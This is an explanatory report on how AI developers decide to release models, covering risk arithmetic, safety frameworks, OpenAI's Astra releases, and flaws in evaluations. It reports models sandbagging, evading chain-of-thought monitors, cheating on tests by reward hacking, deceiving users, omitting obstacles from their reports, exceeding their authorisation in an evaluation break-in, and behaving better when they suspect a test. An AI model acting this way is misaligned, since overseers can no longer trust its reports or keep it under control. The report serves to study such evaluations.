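| Factor | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| N | Serious attempts per year | Crime records, intelligence about threats, patterns in customers' accounts |
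| s | Chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards | Safeguard tests with a matching attacker, and experience with monitoring and bans |
| p₁ − p₀ | Uplift: success with the system, less success without it | Studies of people working with and without the system; capability tests, which bear on p₁ |
| H | Harm per success | Past incidents and expert analysis of how the harm would happen |

This invented example leaves out H for now. If there are 500 attempts a year, the safeguards fail against 2% of attackers, and the uplift is one percentage point, the release adds 500 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.1 successes a year, or about one every ten years. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, so s is 1 and the release adds 5 successes a year, even though the model's capability is the same.

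An easy mistake with this formula is to use the attack success rate per prompt as s, which is the chance that an attacker gets through at least once in the whole attempt. If a filter fails on 1% of prompts, s is 0.87 for an attacker with 200 independent tries, and the release then adds more than 4 successes a year, almost as many as with open weights.

Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the people who get past the safeguards may differ from the rest. Suppose 100 of the 500 attackers are experts, who get through 10% of the time, and the other 400 are novices, who never do. The average for s is still 2%. If only the experts gain from the system, by 5 percentage points each, the average uplift is still one point, but the release adds 0.5 successes a year, five times the first estimate. If only the novices gain from it, the release adds none. A developer therefore needs to estimate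 the factors for each type of attacker and add up the results.

Whether 0.1 successes a year is acceptable depends on H, the harm from each success. If the crime is a fraud that costs the victim $5,000, the release adds $500 of expected losses a year. If the crime kills a thousand people, the release adds 100 expected deaths a year, which is a very great harm to accept in exchange for a better assistant.

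Developers rarely say how much risk they would accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that none stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI came fairly close on severity, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it did not give a probability it would accept.

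Nobody can estimate all four factors with confidence, and the model leaves out the benefits of a release and any harm the system does on its own initiative. It is useful for showing which factor a developer's argument depends on. The two main arguments for release depend on different factors.

### When a developer argues from inability

The *argument from inability* is that the system can't give meaningful help with the harm, even to someone who tries as hard as a real attacker would to get it. If that is true, p₁ − p₀ is close to zero, and so is the added harm, however many people try and however weak the safeguards are. The argument still holds if someone finds a jailbreak or steals the model, and it is nearly the only one available to a developer that publishes its models' weights.

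The argument that a model isn't capable enough to cause a given harm holds only under demanding conditions. The testers' elicitation has to be at least as strong as anything the expected attackers could manage, including further training if attackers will have the weights. The tasks have to be ones an attacker can't do without, so that failing them rules out the harm. The results also have to leave a margin for improvement after release, since people will build better harnesses and tokens will get cheaper.

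Repeated failures at the dangerous task itself are usually too weak to show that a model adds little risk. A model that fails 100 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 3%. If it raised people's chance of success by 3 percentage points and there were no safeguards, 500 attempts a year would produce 15 additional successes. The argument that the model adds little risk is much more convincing when it fails at something far easier that every route to the harm requires.

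The failures also have to be genuine. A model that deliberately underperforms in a test is *sandbagging*, and developers look for signs of this in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT‑6 Astra reports that the model could sandbag without its monitors noticing when it was instructed to evade them. A chain of thought with no signs of sandbagging therefore no longer adds much support to an argument from inability, although this result isn't evidence that Astra sandbags unprompted.

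The argument that a model lacks dangerous capabilities has weakened mainly because models have become more capable. In July 2026 a single release could still rest on that argument in some areas and on safeguards in others. OpenAI treated its GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so it had to rely on safeguards there, but it judged that none of them reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of AI itself (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Four months later, GPT‑6.2 Astra reached that threshold too. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's models went from their first "High" rating in February 2026 to "Critical", the next level up, in September.

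### When a developer argues from safeguards

The *argument from safeguards* is that although the system could help with the harm, its safeguards and access limits prevent enough of it. The safeguards have to make s small, and the access limits reduce N by keeping some attackers from using the system at all.

This argument holds only if the attackers in the tests are at least as capable as those the developer expects, and the configuration they attack is the one customers will get. The developer also has to keep the weights secure, because a thief can remove the safeguards as easily as someone who downloads an open model. After release, it has to keep finding and closing gaps, because a figure for s that was right in September may otherwise be wrong by November.

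Experts have found ways past the safeguards of every system that UK AISI has tested, so a developer has to claim that the people who get through will add an acceptable amount of harm, not that nobody will get through. This claim gets harder to support as uplift grows. In the invented case, if a new model raises the uplift from one percentage point to ten, s has to fall from 2% to 0.2% to keep the added harm the same. Safeguards that were good enough for the last model may therefore be inadequate for the next one, even if they work as well as before.

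The argument also covers only misuse by people. Harmful actions that a model takes on its own require a further argument, either that the model is very unlikely to attempt them or that monitoring would stop it in time.

### How the frameworks turn evidence into a decision

The large developers have written policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that connect these arguments to a decision. They rely on a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. The safety case depends on the model's inability to cause harm below the threshold and on safeguards above it. The table compares three frameworks as they stood in 2025.

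| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | "High" and "Critical" levels for each tracked risk | Thresholds that trigger successive AI Safety Levels (ASL) | Critical Capability Levels, mostly without gradations |
| What the safeguards must achieve | They "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | At ASL‑3, attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get consistent help towards a catastrophe | The developer's safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, is adequate |
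| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance councils |

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at either of its two levels, High or Critical. At Critical, it also requires them during development, when only the company's own staff and systems can use the model.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The version in force since February 2026 centres on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the risks of its models, and on published plans for safety work. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under a rule like this, the risk a developer accepts depends partly on what its rivals are doing. Stelling and colleagues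 noticed similar comparisons with competitors in several frameworks and warned that these comparisons could lead the whole industry to lower its standards.

European law gives the frameworks more force. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. Each signatory has to give the EU's AI Office a framework that defines tiers of risk in advance, explains how the developer will judge whether each risk is acceptable, and allows a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not put the model on the market until it has reduced the risk. It also has to report its reasoning to the AI Office and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. The Code leaves the developer to propose the acceptable level of risk, so two signatories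 could both comply while accepting different levels.

California's law SB‑53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

The frameworks are vaguest about how good the safeguards have to be, which is the question that matters most to the argument from safeguards. The December 2025 review scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company scored above 10% for measurable standards that its safeguards had to meet before release. No framework contained a limit such as "attackers succeed less than 1% of the time", which would have counted. The companies did somewhat better on standards expressed in words. OpenAI did best, with separate aims for resisting jailbreaks, monitoring use and restricting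 access to vetted users. Anthropic had a standard for ASL‑3 but none for ASL‑4, the next level up. No company showed that its safeguards would keep the residual risk below a stated limit.

The review has limits. It scored the companies' written promises, so a company with good practices but a vague document would do badly. SaferAI, the nonprofit that produced the review, helped write the framework of G42, which finished third of the 12. The low overall scores (the median was 18%) also partly reflect a comparison with industries that have had decades to develop their standards. But the finding that criteria are missing doesn't depend much on the scoring, since a reader can check whether a document contains a number.

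A percentage means little without a stated attacker, but a company could state the attacker too. For example, it could commit to releasing a model only if a team of experts needs at least 40 hours to find a general bypass. Outsiders could then check whether it had kept its commitment, which they can't do with the wording "sufficiently minimize".

### GPT‑6 Astra: critical capability, restricted release

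OpenAI's decision on GPT‑6 Astra shows how the argument from safeguards works in practice. In July 2026, agents running a cyber evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its research environment.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. This is a cautious way to apply a threshold, because OpenAI began to strengthen its safeguards once it could no longer show that Astra was below that level, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous.

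OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that became public between June and August. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led work, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating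 system to gain full control from an ordinary account. OpenAI published the V8 results for a version with fewer cyber restrictions than the default product, and the less restricted version is the right one for a capability claim.

OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was unable to cause harm, so it had to address the risks that criminals might misuse the model and that the model might take unauthorised actions on its own. To limit misuse, it combined training to refuse, classifiers that check for harmful activity, stricter refusals for accounts that looked risky, and later detection of abuse. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol.

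That comparison is probably biased in Astra's favor. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI explains that it generated the attacks in its fixed jailbreak tests to get past earlier models, so it expected those models to do worse. To see whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an automated attacker that it hadn't used in training. It also tried attackers that adapt over several turns, and counted the model as successful only if it withheld unsafe help in every attempt the attacker was allowed. This adaptive test comes much closer to measuring s in the added-harm model, since a real attacker needs to succeed only once.

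OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and other protections in the finished product, so an attacker's chance of getting through in practice should be lower than 8.5%. In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but did not give a success rate for attacks on the model and its protections combined. Readers can see that the protections had improved, but not how OpenAI decided that the improvement was enough.

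To test whether the model would misbehave on its own, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident and left surrounding security systems open to attack as bait. Sol targeted these systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. As a further safeguard, OpenAI added monitoring that checks Astra's reasoning and actions and stops work that looks unauthorised.

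OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first and ChatGPT's paying users followed within days. OpenAI set the standard version to refuse advanced cyber tasks, including writing code that demonstrates an exploit. A small group of testers could use the model for these tasks, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

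OpenAI in effect made a separate decision about each configuration. The public version has very many potential attackers, so it needs a very small s. The version for defenders refuses less, but few people can use it and OpenAI knows who they are. This is a sensible way to release a dangerous model, provided the refusals in the public version hold and the vetting works.

Monitoring is the weakest part of the case. It depends partly on reading Astra's chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI told it to evade the internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

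### GPT‑6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to release an update, GPT‑6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model was not good enough at staying within the scope of what users had authorised, or at telling them what work it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions, and it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

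The deciding evidence was about propensity. Jain's explanation doesn't concern a capability threshold or a failed safeguard, and OpenAI had already released a model at the Critical level, so capability alone can't explain why it held this update back. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's report, the update was better in other ways, including on a problem OpenAI calls "laziness". An assistant that works harder with less supervision is more useful, but it also has more opportunities to exceed its instructions. Jain acknowledged that safety involves trade-offs.

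The company kept the underlying model for further training and didn't treat the whole 6.1 generation as unfit. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 26 October 2026, covers GPT‑6.1 Terra and includes tests of whether the model respects warnings, resists bait and avoids deceiving users.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT‑6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT‑6.2 Sol. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after another pause, and had cut off their internet access. Both new models are rated Critical in cybersecurity. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, in a test with recent flaws in V8 and Chrome, the new Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT‑6 Astra.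 The outside firm Irregular found that none of the models could break into a fully protected target.

Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both models performed much like GPT‑6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They also resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests, so OpenAI adjusted the point at which they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

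Leaving out obstacles is uncomfortably close to one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra. OpenAI's decisions may still be consistent, because GPT‑6.2 Astra could be much more honest than the earlier model. But OpenAI's explanation in September gave no figure for the threshold that GPT‑6.1 Astra had missed, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT‑6.2 Astra met the same threshold or a lower one.

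PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* makes a different complaint, that OpenAI put capabilities on general sale only two weeks after restricting them to vetted security teams. This is true of the underlying model, but the public gets a different configuration. Infobae reports that OpenAI made the default refusals so strict that the new models are less useful than GPT‑6 Astra even for permitted security work. The complaint would be right if users could easily get around the refusals, and the early jailbreak results are a reason to want more evidence on whether they can.

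### Propensity, usability, monitoring and withdrawal

The added-harm model starts with an attacker, so it does not cover a system that does harm on its own, but a similar calculation can estimate that harm. Suppose customers give an agent 10 million tasks a year, the agent attempts a seriously harmful unauthorised action in one task in a million, and monitoring stops 80% of those actions. The agent would then carry out two such actions a year.

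Testing can hardly show that a model takes a harmful action in as few as one in a million tasks, because an evaluator would need about 3 million tasks without a harmful action to show this at 95% confidence. In OpenAI's largest simulation, which used more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is good evidence of an improvement, but even if Astra had received no flags, the simulation could only have shown that the rate was below about one in 18,000. For rare and serious actions, the decision therefore has to rely heavily on monitoring after release.

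Monitoring has to be fast enough as well as accurate. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI introduced software meant to flag unusual behaviour by its agents within 15 minutes. This could limit an attack that takes hours, but it could be too late to stop an agent from deleting a customer's files, which can take seconds.

A dangerous capability matters less to the release decision if only experts can get the system to use it, which is why uplift can differ so much between novices and experts. Safeguards also affect the decision because they make the product less useful to honest customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A safeguard may do more harm than good if it stops defenders from repairing flaws that attackers find by other means, and the added-harm model would not show this.

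The ability to withdraw a system limits how long a mistake can last. If 500 attempts are spread evenly over a year and the developer withdraws the model after four days, only five or six occur before the withdrawal. A developer can withdraw a hosted model this way, but not published weights.

On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw an update that had made GPT‑4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering and agreeable. The company had finished releasing the update three days earlier, and users had soon posted examples of the model praising plainly bad ideas.

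OpenAI later explained that its offline evaluations had looked good and that users who tried the update in a trial had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and it relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions. It concluded that this had been the wrong decision and said it would in future treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative. The shelving of GPT‑6.1 Astra 17 months later is consistent with that promise.

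The rollback worked because ordinary users could see the fault within days and restoring the old version ended it. Withdrawing a model protects much less against someone who quietly uses it to prepare an attack, because the developer may not find out until after the damage is done, and the attacker keeps whatever the model has already provided.

### Developers as judges in their own case

In all these cases the developer chose the tests, ran most of them, set the standard and decided whether its own product had met it. A delay can lose a company customers and investment. OpenAI released GPT‑6.2 Astra while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and, as Bloomberg notes, days before its rival Anthropic was due to list on the stock market. The people who decide may be sincere and still find an ambiguous result more reassuring than an outsider would.

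Other dangerous industries guard against this by giving someone inside the company the job of objecting. Stelling and colleagues found little of this in the frameworks. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so a company can skip them without breaking its own rules.

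The decision to shelve GPT‑6.1 Astra is evidence that OpenAI does not always bend its standards to suit its business. It gave up a planned product on the eve of its developer conference, on the same day that Anthropic launched a competing model. However, OpenAI was under unusual pressure. The Hugging Face break-in had drawn public attention, a Senate hearing was due that week, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

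Outside evaluators are a partial remedy, especially if they try to falsify the developer's claims, as Apollo Research proposes, and have access like METR's at Anthropic. The tests of GPT‑6.2 Astra show why a second set of tests is useful. As Mowshowitz reads the results, OpenAI's own biology tests found very little progress since GPT‑6 Astra, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed, but differences between the tests could also explain the gap.

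The outside evaluators did not all agree with one another either. SecureBio, another group that tested the model's biological capabilities, found improvements in some areas and declines in others. OpenAI still had to decide how much weight to give each result. Evaluators who depend on a developer for access, and often for payment, also have a reason not to antagonize it.

Evaluators of this kind can advise against a release but cannot stop one. In the European Union, the AI Act allows the Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. To use this power well, Commission officials would need enough evidence to disagree with the developer, so they too depend on what the developer's reports contain and how much outside evaluators have been able to check.

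## How the same flaw distorts each answer differently

Suppose a developer reports that a model refused a fifth of the tasks in a test. This can make the model look too safe or too dangerous, depending on what the developer claims. The refusals make the score too low if the claim is about capability, but they are what the tester wanted to count if it is about safeguards.

Other flaws also distort each answer differently. OpenAI asks evaluators to check each result for refusals, reward hacking, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging. A pass or fail mark reveals none of these, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators have to examine the *log*, the full record of instructions, actions and outputs in a run.

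### Refusals

A model can refuse openly, or it can stop engaging with a task without explaining why. Kirgis and colleagues call these hard and soft refusals, and find that scoring programs record both as failures. Soft refusals are harder to spot because they look like inability, so an evaluator who corrects only for hard refusals will still underestimate what the model can do. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that a review of 6,390 transcripts from its automated tests found both refusals and faults in tool use.

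In a safeguard test, the same confusion causes the opposite mistake. If the model stopped because it lacked the skill, and the evaluator counts this as a refusal, the safeguards look stronger than they are. A more skilled model with the same refusal training might produce the harmful answer.

Comparisons are harder to get right, because correcting for the flaw can distort them as much as the flaw does. Suppose systems A and B can both solve the same 70 of 100 exercises. A refuses 20 of the harder ones, including 6 it could have solved, and B refuses none.

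| Treatment of the 20 exercises that A refused | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 64% | 70% |
| Leave them out for A only | 80% | 70% |
| Leave them out for both | 80% | 80% |

Only the last row shows that the two systems are equally able, and only on the 80 exercises that both attempted. The first row is still the right one for a customer choosing between the products, because she has to do any refused tasks herself.

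It is better to avoid the refusals in the first place. In the GPT‑5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that it gave both CAISI and UK AISI a launch version of the model and a version that refused fewer cyber tasks. CAISI's experts used the launch version and switched to the other when it refused. AISI notes that the public doesn't get models with their cyber classifiers switched off, so a harmful action in a test without those classifiers isn't a failure of the public product's safeguards.

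When a developer argues that a model is safe to release because it is unable to cause harm, scoring refusals as failures makes the model look safer than it is. A developer that argues from safeguards may count refusals as evidence if someone tried to get around them, but may count them only once. In the added-harm model, p₁ is the success rate of people who have already got past the safeguards. If the developer measures p₁ with refusals switched on and then multiplies it by a small s, the same refusals reduce both factors.

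### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is earning credit through a shortcut, without doing the work the test was meant to measure. CAISI found a simple case in its logs. GPT‑4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a specific known vulnerability. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program recorded a success.

GPT‑4o's success doesn't show that the model could exploit that vulnerability, but it does show that the model could knock an unprotected server offline. Other shortcuts are useless outside the test. When OpenAI's o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made a check in some software fail, it disabled the check. The program then passed the tests but still had the bug.

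METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Counting cheating as success can greatly inflate its time horizons. According to OpenAI, GPT‑5.4's successes at first implied a horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of these successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting them.

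GPT‑5.6 Sol was a harder case. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model that METR had tested in its ReAct harness. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
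|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The way evaluators score cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model honestly solves two of ten long tasks, honestly fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the five tasks where it cheated are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

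If an evaluator counts cheating as failure, the score measures what the model achieves within the rules. An employer would want to know this, and it is a fair basis for comparison if the evaluator treats every system the same way. The score may understate capability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have solved the task properly if the shortcut hadn't been there.

Excluding attempts in which the model cheated makes sense only if the remaining attempts are typical. If a model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, the estimate will be too high. In Sol's case, the exclusion also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs from 13 hours to more than a year.

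Cheating can count as success when the claim is about reaching a result by any means, as long as those means would work outside the test. For example, a criminal trying to crash a server can use any flaw that works. But reading a hidden test suite doesn't help with a real job that has no such suite, so the 270-hour figure is very weak evidence of how long a real task Sol could complete.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement because they depended too heavily on which cheating attempts the reviewers detected and how they scored them. The highest figure was also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Even the lowest could be too high if cheating went undetected, or too low if the model took shortcuts on tasks it could have solved. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

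The comparison with other models is equally unstable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating were counted as success, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

METR still judged that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. That seems reasonable when a measurement fails, but it makes the judgement less independent than a successful measurement would have. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

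An evaluator measuring a model's propensity to cheat should count every attempt, including the failures. CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, every model guessed at the secret string in at least one task, and none guessed correctly. These guesses didn't inflate any scores, but they are still evidence of how the models behave.

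A low cheating rate isn't always reassuring, either. METR took some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. METR might worry more about a future model that showed far less misbehaviour, since the model could have learned to hide it.

In a safeguard test, the program that searches for jailbreaks can also hack its reward. It may find prompts whose answers an automatic judge rates as harmful but which contain nothing useful to an attacker, and this makes the safeguards look too weak. But if a safeguard is supposed to keep an agent within its instructions, cheating by the agent is direct evidence that the safeguard failed. An evaluator who deletes those runs as invalid makes the safeguard look too strong.

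Counting reward hacking as success overstates what the system can do. A developer deciding whether to release the system will then be too cautious if the skill being tested is dangerous, and too optimistic if it is useful.

Asking the model is a poor way to detect cheating. AISI found that every model it had tested for this behaviour tried to cheat, and that the models often didn't mention it in their chain of thought. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports five models and a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT‑5.4. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time.

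The evaluator therefore has to examine what the model did. CAISI has language models review the transcripts using a rubric of the known ways to cheat on each benchmark. People then check the flagged attempts that succeeded. CAISI acknowledges that this process may miss some cheating. Rescoring is also not as good as closing the loophole and running the task again, which shows whether the model can solve it without cheating.

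### Contamination

*Contamination* means that the system has been exposed to the answers, or something close to them. This can happen in training, if the benchmark's tasks are in the training data, or during the test. GPT‑5 solved some Cybench challenges by searching the web for write-ups of the original competitions and extracting the secret string from them. CAISI also found that it had accidentally left one solution in a configuration file that agents could open. Using a benchmark newer than the model rules out contamination in training, but not during the test.

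Contamination usually makes a capability estimate too high. But looking something up isn't always improper. CAISI's criterion is whether the information would be available in the realistic setting the test imitates. For example, a programmer fixing a new bug can search the manual but can't copy a fix that hasn't been written yet.

Cutting off the internet altogether would create a different error. CAISI allowed access on one coding benchmark so that agents could install software they needed, and AISI allows it in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. OpenAI instead recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before it starts solving it.

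The effect on a comparison depends on which system saw more of the answers. Among the models CAISI checked on Cybench, only o3 and GPT‑5 solved challenges using answers they had found online, o3 once and GPT‑5 three times. This gave them a small advantage over the other models in these 2025 results. If both systems have seen the same answers, the gap between them shrinks. Suppose A and B have both memorised the same 40 of 100 tasks, and A would beat B by 10 percentage points on unfamiliar ones. They score the same on the 40 memorised tasks, so A's overall lead is only 6 points.

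Safeguard tests err in the other direction, because a model trained on a published set of attacks may have learned to refuse those particular prompts, which makes it look better protected than it is. OpenAI guarded against this by including unfamiliar attacks in its tests of GPT‑6 Astra.

Contamination can make a developer too cautious about a release by inflating a dangerous capability score, or not cautious enough about the same release by lowering the attack success rate.

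### Broken tasks

Some tasks have a wrong answer key, missing files, unreliable tools or ambiguous instructions. Most of these faults make a capable system fail.

Kirgis and colleagues studied τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had an answer key that conflicted with the airline's own policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. An agent's score was the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts. The average score across 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0% once the team removed the faulty tasks. This implies that the agents averaged only about 1.6% on the faulty half.

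Throwing out tasks just because systems fail them would inflate the scores. The team used very low success rates as a clue to possible faults, along with tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, but it then had language models judge each answer without seeing the original mark and checked every task by hand. The team was still looking mainly for answers that deserved more credit than they got, so it was less likely to notice tasks that were too generous.

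OpenAI's list of broken problems includes environments with hidden answer files, or with a software history that contains the finished repair. These faults raise scores while others lower them, so an evaluator who knows only that a benchmark has faults doesn't know which way to adjust the result.

Unsolvable tasks shrink the gap between two systems, even though both attempt the same tasks. If half of the tasks are unsolvable, a 10-point lead on the sound ones becomes a 5-point lead overall. The paired margin of error shrinks in about the same proportion, so the lead is about as statistically significant but looks half as large. A wrong answer key can reverse the ranking if the better system answers correctly and the worse one gives the key's wrong answer.

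Flaws in a safeguard test can make safeguards look stronger or weaker than they are. If the email tool crashes before the agent reads a planted message, the hijacking attack fails and the agent looks secure. Harmless requests in the test set make safeguards look weaker than they are, as in the study that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised.

A developer that argues its system lacks a capability should worry most about unsolvable tasks, because the system will fail them no matter how capable it is. The remedy is to repair or remove the faulty tasks and rescore every system on the same corrected set. Whoever decides which tasks to remove shouldn't know which system the removal will help.

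### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can lead the model to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, or to behave unusually well. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, by Apollo Research, reports that GPT‑5 sometimes sandbagged to keep its capabilities, which it needed for a long-term goal.

Apollo later tested whether GPT‑5.5 would do badly on purpose if it had information suggesting that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its deployment. The model still answered every question correctly on two question sets. On a third task, where the incentive was to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. It was the first OpenAI model that didn't sandbag on any of Apollo's tasks of this kind.

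Its reasoning traces complicated this good result. On the third task, 52% of the samples with the incentive showed moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment, and in some the model called the task a sandbagging test. None of the counterfactual samples, which lacked the incentive, showed such signs.

The scores show that GPT‑5.5 can answer the questions and that it didn't hold back under this incentive, but not that it would be as honest if it believed the threat. The contrast between 52% and 0% suggests that the incentive itself revealed to the model that it was being tested, so at least half of the samples are weak evidence of how it would behave if it believed the incentive was real.

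The other 48% are more reassuring. Even if they included all of the model's wrong answers, it would have got more than 99% of that group right. Stated suspicion therefore can't explain all of its honesty, but unstated suspicion might, since a model can recognise a test without saying so. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, which examined the model's internal activity and found unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for stated awareness. None of this rules out sandbagging in other tests, such as tests of biological skill.

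Working with OpenAI, Apollo found direct evidence that a model can behave better when it is aware of being tested. Apollo edited o3's reasoning and measured how often the model took *covert actions*, meaning that it misrepresented or concealed something its users or developers would consider important. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. An ordinary test would therefore have made o3 look considerably more honest than it was when it didn't suspect a test.

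How often a model refuses harmful requests can also depend on the kind of test it suspects. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave Qwen3‑32B, an open-weight model, 55 harmful requests, 500 times each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it wrote that the user was testing its capabilities, such as its skill at following instructions, and 79.8% when it wrote that the user was testing its safety.

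Part of that difference could come from the requests, because the most blatant ones might cause both the suspicion and the refusal. To check, the researchers took runs with no sign of awareness, replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a remark about a test, and let the model continue. The model refused 48.8% of the time after a remark that the user might be testing its ability to follow complex instructions, 58.7% after a plain "testing me", and 70.7% after a remark that the user might be testing its ability to refuse.

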